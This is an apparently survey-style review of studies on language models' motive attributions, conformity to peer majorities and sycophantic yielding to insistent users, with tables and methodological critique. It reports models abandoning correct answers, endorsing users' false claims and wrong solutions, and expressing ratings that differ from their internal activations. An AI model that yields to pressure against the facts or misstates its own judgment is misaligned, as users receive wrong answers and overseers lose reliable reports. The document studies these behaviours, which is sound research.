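Motivational vigilance depends on judging people's motives, and models can judge motives differently from people even when their moral judgments agree. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a published scenario about Dr Bauer, a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. Bauer either says nothing or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, an outside authority or a newspaper. Respondents rate Bauer's moral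 character and four possible motives on a scale from 1 to 6: duty, helping others, self-interest and hostility (a wish to harm or humiliate the colleague).

Wu and Dreher compared two existing human samples, of 125 and 742 people, with five models that each answered as 200 invented people per condition. For the smaller sample, the models' average character ratings in the four conditions correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. But with only four averages, a high correlation can occur despite large discrepancies. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated Bauer's character practically the same whether Bauer stayed silent or went to the press.

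The motives differed more. The table shows how much each rating changed, in points, when Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent:

| Rating | People | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

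People took reporting as a sign of duty and some hostility, but not of a greater wish to help, whereas every model took it as a sign of wanting to help. In four of the five models, hostility ratings were also less closely related to character ratings than in people. This last result is tentative because many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort such relationships.

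The models' more charitable view could be right, since the scenario doesn't reveal Bauer's true motives. But a researcher who used these models in place of human participants would get roughly the same verdict on whistleblowers that people give, for different reasons than people have.

### Ratings and internal readings

A low hostility rating could mean that the model detects little hostility in the scenario, or that it detects hostility but has been trained not to express it. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to tell which explanation was right for Gemma 4 12B, an open model whose activations they could read. For each motive, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a property of a text from the model's activations. The training data described 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in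 the stated reason for the person's action.

They then gave Gemma the whistleblower scenario and took two measurements just before it answered. The internal reading came from the probe, and the expressed rating came from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6. They put both on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing motive. When Bauer reported to the compliance office, the results were:

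| Motive | Internal reading | Expressed rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Hostility | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Gemma's ratings for self-interest and hostility didn't differ significantly from the internal readings, so Wu and Shi found no sign of a harsher hidden judgment. Its ratings for duty and helping others were well above the internal readings. The duty rating was even higher than the one Gemma gave to texts that state duty as the reason.

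To check whether the probes could detect hostility in this scenario, Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Bauer wanted to harm the colleague. The internal hostility reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A subtler sentence that only gave Bauer a reason for resentment raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20 on the same scale. These results are good evidence that the probe responds to hostility, though a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in another form. The finding of no suppression is less certain for hostility than for self-interest, because the estimated differences lie at the edge of their 95% intervals.

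Wu and Shi also shifted Gemma's activations towards hostility. A large enough shift raised the average hostility rating to the human level, but it also raised the self-interest and helping ratings. Small shifts in the opposite direction barely changed the duty rating, while large ones lowered it steeply. No single adjustment reproduced the human pattern, which fits the idea that the low hostility ratings and the high duty ratings have different causes.

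Gemma's free-text answers differed even more from people's. In a similar scenario about an insurance employee, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, depending on the condition, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, about moving an armchair, it was 7% or less.

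Four newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, also rated the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. Their internal activations aren't public, so the cause may not be the same as in Gemma.

If models are equally charitable towards people who give them advice, they will overestimate λ. In the worked case above, a recommendation from the self-interested adviser with a commission should raise belief in the product to 0.53. A listener who wrongly put that adviser's λ at 0.5 would reach 0.64, or 0.79 if they put it at 0.8. Nobody has tested whether models that are charitable towards a whistleblower are also charitable towards a salesperson. In both the grudge result and the sponsored videos, models made more use of a motive once the prompt drew attention to it. A test could therefore compare an advert that leaves the reader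 to infer the commission with an otherwise identical one that states it.

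## Consensus pressure and conformity

Several people who agree can sway a listener even if none of them is an expert or offers an argument. Asch's line-judging task showed how strong this influence can be in people.

### Asch's results in people

On the critical trials, the confederates all named the same wrong line, and students named it too about 32% of the time. About three quarters of the students did so at least once. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that roughly 68% of the responses on these trials were independent, a result that descriptions of the experiment tend to underplay.

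*The power of social influence* replicated the result with five confederates and found an error rate of 33%. Paying participants for correct answers lowered it to 25%.

Asch also ran a version in which one confederate gave the correct answer, and conformity fell to about 5.5%. One ally barely shrinks the majority, so students who were just counting votes should have conformed almost as often as before. The drop makes more sense if many of them found it hard to disagree alone, or if unanimity had made them doubt what they saw.

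### Conformity, copying and sound updating

A model's conformity rate is the share of trials with a wrong majority in which the model gives the majority's answer. Researchers often use only questions that the model answers correctly on its own, so that every conforming answer is a change from right to wrong. But a model can change its answer for reasons that have little to do with social pressure.

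A model that appears to conform may just be continuing a pattern, because the peers' lines all end in the same letter. The experiments on source credibility showed how easily repetition can be mistaken for a majority. To reduce the problem, a researcher can report the majority without repeating its answer. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the list of answers with one sentence saying that all previous participants had chosen B. Conformity fell substantially, which suggests that the repeated letters had caused part of it.

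Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked models for their views on topics such as green energy and told them only what percentage of their peers disagreed. The models still changed their answers, so copying doesn't fully explain conformity. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched when only a minority did.

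Following a majority can also be sound reasoning. Suppose a model is 90% sure of option A and divides the rest equally among B, C and D. Each of its peers is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. By Bayes' rule, one peer who says C raises the probability of C from 3% to 13%, two raise it to 41% and three to 76%, so the model should switch after the third. This assumes that the peers reached their answers independently. If they copied one another, or are three copies of one model that makes the same mistakes every time, they count as one peer and the model should keep A. Conformity prompts usually list only the peers' answers, so the model has to guess whether the peers are independent.

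A model may also conform because the prompt names or resembles Asch's study, which its training text describes.

### Early measurements

Zhu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Up to nine invented participants gave the same wrong answer before the model replied, and the models generally conformed more as the number of participants grew. When the participants gave wrong answers that differed from one another, adding more participants had little effect on Llama-3-8B's accuracy, so that model was responding to the agreement among the answers rather than to the longer dialogue.

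Across 57 exam subjects, Llama-3-8B conformed more in subjects where its knowledge was weaker (a correlation of −0.78). Models were also less confident at the start on questions where they conformed at least once than on questions where they never did. This pattern would appear if models were reasonably treating others' answers as evidence, but also if they were simply copying them, because any pressure changes a weakly held answer more easily than a firm one.

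Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced conformity in all four models, so training a model to be a helpful assistant doesn't necessarily make it conform more to a group. Adding a participant who gave a different wrong answer also reduced conformity, mainly in the two models most prone to it. This dissenter broke the group's unanimity, as the ally did in Asch's experiments, but didn't support the right answer.

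Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning. Six scripted peers answer each question before the model does. In some versions the model first sees five earlier rounds, in which the peers were consistently right or consistently wrong. The table gives the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly with the peers present:

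| Model | Peers wrong, no earlier rounds | Peers right earlier, now wrong | Peers wrong earlier, now right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

Weng and colleagues call all of these conformity rates, but the last column measures something close to the opposite. The peers give the right answer there, so a model that gets the question wrong has departed from the group. It may have learned to distrust the peers, or it may have treated the wrong answers in earlier rounds as examples to imitate.

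This changes the meaning of BenchForm's main result on majority size. Llama3-70B abandoned a correct answer that the majority shared at a rate of 69.9% when the majority had six peers and 32.6% when it had three. These figures are weak evidence of how persuasive a wrong majority of three would be, even though the drop resembles the familiar effect of a smaller group.

A single dissenter raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate from 30.0% to 39.9%, whereas an ally sharply reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. It is also unclear which condition produced this result. Weng and colleagues attribute the rise to the version in which reliable peers turn wrong, but 30.0% is their published rate for the version in which unreliable peers turn right. The dissenter would be an ally in the first version but would add support for a wrong answer in the second.

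Even the first column probably overstates conformity, because it counts any wrong answer, including ones the peers didn't give, and doesn't correct for answers that would have changed anyway. When its peers were wrong, Llama3-70B lost 14.7% of its correct answers, but its overall accuracy changed by only 2.2 points. If it answered 60% of the questions correctly on its own, it lost about 9 points of accuracy and must have regained about 7 by correcting other answers, even though no peer suggested the right ones. Much of the 14.7% may therefore be ordinary instability in the model's answers.

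### Ten sentences and many samples

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou avoided that problem by sampling repeatedly. In October 2026 they tested six frontier models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on ten sentences, each with a missing word. One sentence was about hikers motivated by stories of a ______ view at the top.

Each model first filled each blank 100 times without being given options, to show which words it favoured. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, at three distances in meaning from its favourite. The main test was multiple choice, with two words of interest and two fillers. The model answered either alone or after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word of interest that it chose less often when alone.

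How far the models conformed depended heavily on the word. The table shows the average effect of ten participants when the alternative was the model's favourite word:

| Word chosen by the participants | Increase in its share (points) |
|---|---|
| One the model sometimes wrote itself | 49 |
| Unused, nearly the same meaning as the favourite | 30 |
| Unused, partly similar meaning | 24 |
| Unused, very different meaning | 0 |

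The models ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with an average of 49. A single participant produced an average increase of 22 points. Going from five participants to ten changed the averages by less than 3 points, and some models conformed less to ten than to five.

The effect on individual questions could be abrupt. For the hikers' view, GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" when alone, but did so 9% of the time after one participant had and 99% of the time after two had. Even ten participants choosing "obstructed", however, had no effect.

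In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's study, the group drew the models to its own answer rather than making them generally less accurate. The models chose a filler in only 583 of 197,976 trials. The researchers also computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the four options' shares. In 1,564 of 1,584 comparisons, it was within 2 points of the change in the share of the majority's word alone.

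These models conform, but mostly when choosing between acceptable answers, such as "spectacular" and "breathtaking", which complete the sentence about equally well. Asch's confederates named a line that was plainly the wrong length. The closest equivalent here is a word like "obstructed", for which the average effect was zero.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate words the model already uses with informational influence and unused words with normative influence, though they use the terms only as labels. The results don't require two kinds of influence. Suppose the group multiplies the odds of its word by 20, whatever the word. A word with an initial probability of 30% rises to 90%, one at 1% rises to 17%, and one at 0.01% rises only to 0.2%. The same influence can therefore make a favoured word much more likely while changing the probability of an absurd word too little to detect in 100 samples.

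Copying could explain part of that effect, since no condition repeated a word without attributing it to participants. Ten repetitions of "obstructed" show that copying alone can't override meaning, but it could determine the choice between two suitable words.

### Whose majority it is

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) varied who the other participants were. The researchers tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks, from a text version of Asch's line-comparison task to logic puzzles. Seven peers each gave an answer letter with no explanation. The researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own, and counted an answer as conforming only if it matched the majority's.

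With unlabelled peers, the models conformed on 13.3% of trials. Llama-3.2-3B conformed on 40.8%, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Each model tended to conform most on tasks that were hard for the other models. Larger models solved more of the tasks. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters, only 2 of 36 model-task pairs had a conformity rate above 20%.

The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled every peer. The table gives the conformity rate when all seven wrong peers came from the model's own group or from the other one. The models either gave only a letter or explained their reasoning first:

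| Groups | Own group, letter only | Other group, letter only | Own group, with reasoning | Other group, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |

Reasoning halved conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the difference between groups. Without reasoning, models gave less weight to a majority from the other group, except when that group was human. Arbitrary colour labels had the largest effect.

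People show the same pattern more strongly. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Dominic Abrams and others in which conformity was 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from another group. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication of Asch in Bosnia and Herzegovina that also found more conformity to an in-group majority.

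Allies worked differently in models. When one of the seven unlabelled peers gave the correct answer, average conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, which isn't a significant change. The effect of more allies depended on the size of the model, as these rates for letter-only answers show:

| Correct peers out of seven | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
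| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion or more | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The smaller models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until it had nearly lost its majority, as if they were following the vote count. Asch's students needed far less support to resist the majority. The larger models improved with each added ally, but they rarely conformed to begin with.

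The group labels had a stronger effect when the lone correct peer and the majority came from different groups. Averaged over the three kinds of group, conformity to a majority from the model's own group rose from 16.7% to 21.4% when the correct peer was an outsider. Conformity to a majority from the other group fell from 7.6% to 5.2% when the correct peer belonged to the model's own group. A correct peer from the same group as the majority made little difference.

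Labels that claimed safety training or a safety audit had an even larger effect. In the most extreme case, a model described as certified conformed on 35.8% of trials when it faced a wrong majority of certified peers and one correct uncertified peer.

Soffer and colleagues conclude that group identity shapes conformity. Plain copying can't explain their results, because the peers gave the same letters whichever group they belonged to. But a model could still be copying a pattern that includes the group labels. If six lines read "Group Blue: C" and one reads "Group Green: B", a model that belongs to Group Blue can continue the pattern with C. This would explain why an outsider's correct answer strengthens the majority, and why the model's own group has less influence when none of its members has answered. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have only "a shallower association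 between a label and an expected answer".

A researcher could test this by replacing the groups with marks with no social meaning, such as the colour of the paper each answer is written on, and giving the model a sheet in one of those colours. If the effects stayed the same size, group identity would contribute little to them.

### Named and secret ballots

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to separate normative from informational influence. In their scenario, 20 people vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt tells the model that it privately prefers one fruit and that everyone it asked informally prefers the other. The model then votes.

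The two main conditions differ in one sentence, which states either that everyone will see each person's vote or that the ballot is secret. Since the others' opinions are the same in both, Bito and colleagues treat any extra conformity when votes are visible as normative. Deutsch and Gerard used the same logic when they compared students who sat face to face with students behind partitions.

With four peers, four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-5.1 barely responded to naming but conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Expecting to keep working with the same people also increased conformity in four models. Llama-3.1-70B couldn't conform any more because it already did so every time in the named ballot. Llama-3.1-8B responded to none of these changes.

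Bito and colleagues also varied what the peers were said to know. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B conformed more when told that the peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Most of the models thus responded both to what the peers knew and to what the peers would see.

The named ballot is good evidence that describing an audience can change a model's vote. It's weaker evidence of normative influence, because the choice of fruit has no correct answer and the model's preference comes from the prompt rather than its own judgment. The model might just be predicting how an employee in such a story would vote.

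The number of votes is also weak evidence that the result generalizes. Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times, but they set the temperature to 0 or 0.1 for five of the six models, so each rate depends on a few wordings.

They also looked for a difference inside Llama-3.1-70B by comparing the change in its activations from naming the ballot with the change from saying that the peers had seen the room. The two changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers (the successive stages of computation). However, sentences about ballots would probably produce different activations from sentences about lighting even if neither affected the vote. A useful comparison would include other sentences on each subject that leave the vote unchanged.

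### What "private" can mean for a model

A model that answers correctly in private and wrongly in front of the group is harder to interpret. In a person, this pattern would suggest normative influence, since the person apparently knows the answer and goes along anyway. Every flip in Soffer and colleagues' experiment fits the pattern if "in private" just means "alone", but the model gave its solitary answer before it saw the peers' answers. A model that treated those answers as evidence and revised its own would show the same pattern.

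To separate the explanations, an experiment needs a third condition, in which the model sees the peers' answers but the peers won't see its reply. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 2% of the time alone, 10% after seeing the peers' answers but replying in secret, and 25% after seeing them and replying in public. The first increase, of 8 points, can't come from a wish for approval, so it reflects informational influence or copying. The further 15 points come from having an audience. Soffer and colleagues ask questions with correct answers but don't include secret replies. Adding the secret ballot that Bito and colleagues used for votes with no correct answer would provide the missing comparison.

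Even then, the secrecy would exist only in the prompt, because the experimenter reads both replies and the model produces them in the same way. The 15-point difference would show that the model responds to being told about an audience, which matters for agents that share transcripts, but not that the secret reply is what the model really thinks.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) used prompts to assign agents their private beliefs. Groups of 20 agents discussed a policy, such as phasing out petrol leaf blowers. Sixteen were given reasons to oppose it privately, and the other four genuinely supported it. YS asked each agent for its honest opinion before the discussion. The opponents then conformed publicly at average rates ranging from 64% for GPT-4o-mini to 94% for Kimi-K2.7.

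The opponents' prompt included an instruction to share their thoughts "while fitting in" and a statement that most other people seemed to support the policy. Public agreement was therefore partly obedience to the instructions. YS removed both passages in a further test, and conformity rates still ranged from 52% to 92%. The removal lowered Llama 3.3 70B's rate from 92% to 52%, but Kimi-K2.7's only from 94% to 92%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 79% to 89%.

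YS concludes that conformity arises from the interaction between agents rather than from the instructions. However, the shortened prompt still described who had endorsed the policy, a description YS had designed to create social pressure against dissent. The experiment also had no control in which agents with the same assigned belief spoke without that pressure. Some agents might have spoken mildly about the policy anyway, and the scoring counted neutral statements as conforming. Human raters found more conformity in GPT-4o-mini's replies than the keyword-based scoring did, so the scoring didn't inflate the rates overall, at least for that model.

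The honest opinions an agent gives beforehand don't establish that it believes them either, because an agent whose instructions contain a paragraph headed "YOUR PRIVATE BELIEF" can answer the private question by restating that paragraph. Its private and public statements do differ, but both are part of the role it was given.

Another approach is to ask a model afterwards why its answer changed. Weng and colleagues did this with two models for 514 answers that had changed in the presence of peers. The explanations acknowledged peer influence in 160 of 254 cases for Llama3-70B, but in only 7 of 260 for Qwen2-72B. Because all of these answers had changed, the difference may reflect how readily each model acknowledges influence more than how much it was influenced. Each explanation is also a response to a new prompt, and that prompt can itself encourage the model to acknowledge or deny influence.

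Researchers can look for a model's private view in its activations, without relying on what it says. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. It also reviews studies of pressure from a single user or authority figure. In some of these, the model's late layers override or erase the correct answer, while in others parts of the model still signal that the claim it endorses is wrong.

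If the model's original premise is still present in its activations after it yields, the group's answer didn't simply replace the model's own. That doesn't show why the model yielded, because someone who has been persuaded can still remember what they used to think. Measuring the same activations under named and secret ballots would help. If the original premise were equally strong under both but determined the answer only under the secret ballot, that would be much better evidence of normative influence than a changed answer alone.

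## Yielding to a user who insists

In a typical case of sycophancy, a model answers correctly, the user says the answer is wrong without giving a reason, and the model apologises and accepts the user's answer. The pressure comes from one person instead of a group, and preference training may have made models more likely to agree with the user.

The word "sycophancy" covers many behaviours besides yielding to a user who insists. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measured it as accepting false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and not challenging how they framed a problem. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), experts surveyed by Meryl Ye and others disagreed about whether many behaviours were sycophantic, but unwarranted praise was among those they most consistently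 called sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) points out that sycophancy is also harder to measure when a question has no right answer, because there is no error to count.

Researchers often report one rate per model, the share of answers it abandons under pressure. That rate can combine changed answers to questions the model could solve, deference on questions it couldn't, and agreement about matters of taste.

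### Two hundred questions

Yang and colleagues designed their benchmark to separate these behaviours. Its 200 questions cover general knowledge, logic puzzles, systems of linear equations, quantities that nobody has measured, contested policies, clinical facts and personal choices. In each four-turn conversation, the user first asks the question without expressing a view, then pushes a particular answer three times, more directly each time, starting with "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X". If the question has a right answer, the user pushes a wrong one.

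Every question appears in 13 conditions. In one, the user only repeats the answer they are pushing. The other 12 add a sentence before the same words. Eight use fallacies, such as claiming that everyone agrees or that the model agreed earlier, and four express emotions such as joy or despair. The researchers tested eight models with reasoning off, then reran two at maximum reasoning effort, which produced 103,939 graded replies.

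Their main outcome is the share of conversations in which the model's last reply endorses the pushed answer. They left out conversations in which the model had already endorsed it before the first push. The table gives this adoption rate, in percent, for five of the models with reasoning off, and for all eight combined:

| Model | Basic facts | Deep puzzles | Unmeasured quantities | Contested policies | Personal choices |
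|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.1 | 55.3 | 24.6 | 51.4 | 97.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.9 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 2.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 12.5 | 0.7 | 16.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 44.2 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 38.6 |
| All eight models | 1.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 77.0 |

A single rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. With the combined figures, a test of 90% basic facts and 10% personal choices would give a rate of about 9%, and an even split 39%. The mix can also change which model looks worst. Gemini-3-Flash was among the models that yielded least on policy, but it yielded more than any other on unmeasured quantities and personal choices.

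The low rate for facts comes from very easy questions, such as the capital of France (the user insists on Lyon) and the boiling point of water. Models may be less reliable on harder facts. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't give results for each model, so it is hard to tell how much the two studies disagree.

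### The cost of checking a claim

Yang and colleagues explain much of the difference between facts and puzzles by verification cost, which is how expensive it is to check the user's claim. For a logic puzzle, they define it as the smallest number of clues that refute the pushed answer. In a small example, a Swede, a Dane and a Greek live in three houses in a row, numbered from left to right. One owns a cat, one a dog and one a fish. There are four clues:

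1. The Swede owns the fish.
2. The Swede lives in the first house.
3. The Dane lives immediately to the right of the Swede.
4. The dog lives in the third house.

If the user insists that the Swede owns the cat, clue 1 refutes the claim, so the cost is 1. If the user insists that the Dane owns the dog, no single clue or pair of clues is enough. Clue 4 would put the Dane in the third house, but clues 2 and 3 put the Dane in the second, so the cost is 3. (The Dane owns the cat.) In symbols, for a set of clues C and a pushed answer a,

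cost(a) = min { |S| : S ⊆ C, and S contradicts a }

where |S| is the number of clues in S.

The benchmark has 12 pairs of puzzle questions, and the user pushes a wrong answer to each question. The two questions in a pair share the same clues. Refuting the pushed answer takes one clue for the shallow question and 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues for the deep one. All eight models adopted the pushed answer more often on the deep questions, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points. The combined rate rose from 6.4% when one clue was enough to 48.0% when 12 or 16 were needed.

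When an answer to one of these puzzles is hard to refute, the puzzle is usually also hard to solve, so either kind of difficulty could explain the rise. The linear systems help separate the two. Solving eight equations with eight unknowns takes a long calculation, but substituting the user's wrong solution into almost any one of the equations shows that it is wrong. The models ended up adopting the wrong solution in about 6% of conversations, a rate similar to that on the shallow puzzles. GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems at its first attempt, yet endorsed the user's solution in only 1.2% of its final replies.

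However, many concessions were temporary and don't show in the final replies. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the wrong solution at some point in 27.6% of the linear-system conversations, and the wrong answer in 59.8% of the deep-puzzle ones. A user who stopped after one or two pushes would often have left with the wrong answer. Across the eight models, when a model withdrew a concession on a question with a known answer, it returned to the right answer only 23% of the time, and otherwise gave another answer or none.

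### Flips and deference on deep puzzles

On deep puzzles that models could solve reliably, they adopted the user's answer in 11 of 310 conversations (a flip rate of 3.5%). On deep puzzles they usually got wrong, they adopted the user's answer in 114 of 321 (a deference rate of 35.5%). Most concessions therefore came from models that had no reliable answer of their own.

A change from a right answer to a wrong one is not always a flip, because the model may have guessed the right answer. When a model correctly answered a puzzle it usually got wrong, it then conceded in 27 of 70 conversations (38.6%), close to the 34.7% rate when its first answer to such a puzzle was wrong. On puzzles it usually solved, it gave up a correct first answer in only 9 of 301 conversations. Counting every change from right to wrong as a flip would therefore give 36 flips in these two groups, and three quarters of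 them would start from lucky guesses.

The study has no control in which the user asks again without pushing an answer, so these adoption rates don't isolate the effect of the push. This matters most for deep puzzles, where the models gave the pushed answer before any push in 194 of 1,248 conversations. The researchers excluded those conversations, but in some of the others a model might have reached the same wrong answer just by trying the puzzle again. The problem is smaller for shallow puzzles and linear systems, where no model gave the pushed answer before the first push.

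Yang and colleagues tested two models with reasoning, and both stopped conceding on puzzles. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1% of deep puzzles at the first attempt, up from 24.4%, and its adoption rate fell from 12.5% to zero. Claude Sonnet 5's adoption rate fell from 19.2% to zero, but it exceeded its limit of 64,000 tokens on 14 items, mostly the largest puzzles and systems, so the zero rate excludes many of the puzzles it was most likely to fail. Among conversations observed in both settings, Claude's rate fell by 7.8 points.

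### Agreement where nothing can be checked

Reasoning affected personal choices less consistently. Claude Sonnet 5's adoption rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%.

A lower adoption rate isn't clearly better here. One question asks whether to wind down with a warm bath or a slow walk, and the user then insists on the bath. Wanting a bath is a good reason to take one, so a model that recommends it may be using new information about the user's wishes. Muting a friend for a week instead of talking to them is different, because the friend also has an interest in the outcome. The adoption rate counts both cases, so it measures how readily a model endorses a stated preference but not how often it should have objected.

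For questions without a checkable answer, Yang and colleagues attribute resistance to guardrails, rules learned in training that the model would break by agreeing with the user. Inventing an exact number of stars for a distant galaxy would break a rule about truthfulness, and endorsing one side on abortion would break one about neutrality. No such rule covers questions about baths and walks. This account explains the order of the combined rates, but the researchers did not measure the guardrails separately from the behaviour, so saying that DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a weak neutrality guardrail mostly restates its 51.4% adoption rate on contested policies.

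### Question, model and wording

To compare the influence of the question, the model and the style of pressure, Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic model to 18,631 conversations and measured its fit with McFadden's R²:

R² = 1 − ln L(fitted model) / ln L(baseline)

L is the probability that a statistical model gives to the observed results, and the baseline predicts the same adoption rate for every conversation. R² is 0 if the fitted model does no better than the baseline and 1 if it predicts every result with certainty. With all three factors, R² was 0.523. The researchers then removed each factor, along with its interactions with the others:

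| Factor removed | Loss of fit | Remaining R² |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 0.485 | 0.038 |
| Language model | 0.139 | 0.384 |
| Style of pressure | 0.009 | 0.514 |

The losses add up to more than 0.523 because the interactions count towards more than one factor.

The type of question would probably remain important in other tests, but the size of its lead depends on the benchmark, which includes questions about both the capital of France and the choice of a warm bath. In a benchmark of only deep puzzles, the type of question would explain much less. The user pushes an answer in every condition, so the figure for style measures only what the extra sentences add, not how much pressure matters. The logistic model sorts those sentences only into plain repetition, fallacies and emotions.

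Models adopted the user's view in 15.0% of conversations when the user simply repeated it, compared with 12.9% when the user added a fallacy and 13.2% when the user added an emotional appeal. On average, then, neither addition made the models more likely to yield. Rates for the fallacies ranged from 9.1% for an ultimatum ("either you agree with me or you don't care about helping") to 17.4% for the claim that everyone else agrees. When the user claimed to have studied the subject for twenty years, the rate was 15.9%.

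The weak effect of claimed expertise fits Kumar and Chopra's finding that a self-described expert user swayed some models much less than a "verified source" did. This weak effect may not hold for other material. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which most fallacies also reduced models' acceptance of medical misinformation, but appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments increased it.

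Yang and colleagues note that they tested only English questions in short, scripted conversations, without the system prompts, tools or memory that deployed assistants often have. A real user could also respond to what the model says, for instance by attacking a weak step in its explanation.

### Fifty repetitions

In Yang and colleagues' study, the first concession came right after the first push in 84.0% of the conversations that ended in adoption. However, three pushes may be too few to show a gradual effect.

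Jordan Rodriguez and others at the University of Arizona gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", repeating each one 50 times in a single conversation. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the falsehoods least often, in four of 5,000 replies (0.08%), and ChatGPT 3.5 most often, in 12.3% of replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate was 3.1%, and the other four models stayed below 1.5%.

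ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth. In some conversations it switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. The total of 12.3% doesn't show this rise or instability. All seven models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones.

The 15-point rise may have causes besides insistence. Once ChatGPT 3.5 had affirmed a statement, its own mistake became part of the prompt. The length of the conversation could also have made its answers less reliable. A control could repeat an unrelated question 49 times before presenting the false statement, or ask 50 times whether the statement is true without asserting it.

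The scoring may also have raised the rates, because annotators counted a reply that rejected the statement as an affirmation if it introduced another significant falsehood. In a second experiment, the researchers used 33 increasingly forceful prompts, ending in insults. According to *Study*, a University of Arizona news release about the research, DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that nobody could interpret reliably.

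The researchers also showed each model its own mistaken replies in a new conversation. Four models corrected all of theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had only four to correct. The successful corrections suggest that the models still had the relevant knowledge, since they gave the right answer once the earlier conversation was removed.

### Uncertainty before the push

If deference explains most concessions on hard puzzles, a model's uncertainty should predict when it will yield. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this on seven models with exam questions in medicine, economics and business. They asked each question up to 100 times, with ten options, and measured the spread of the answers by their entropy:

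H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of answers that were option a. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same option, 1 bit if its answers split evenly between two options, and 2 bits if they split evenly among four.

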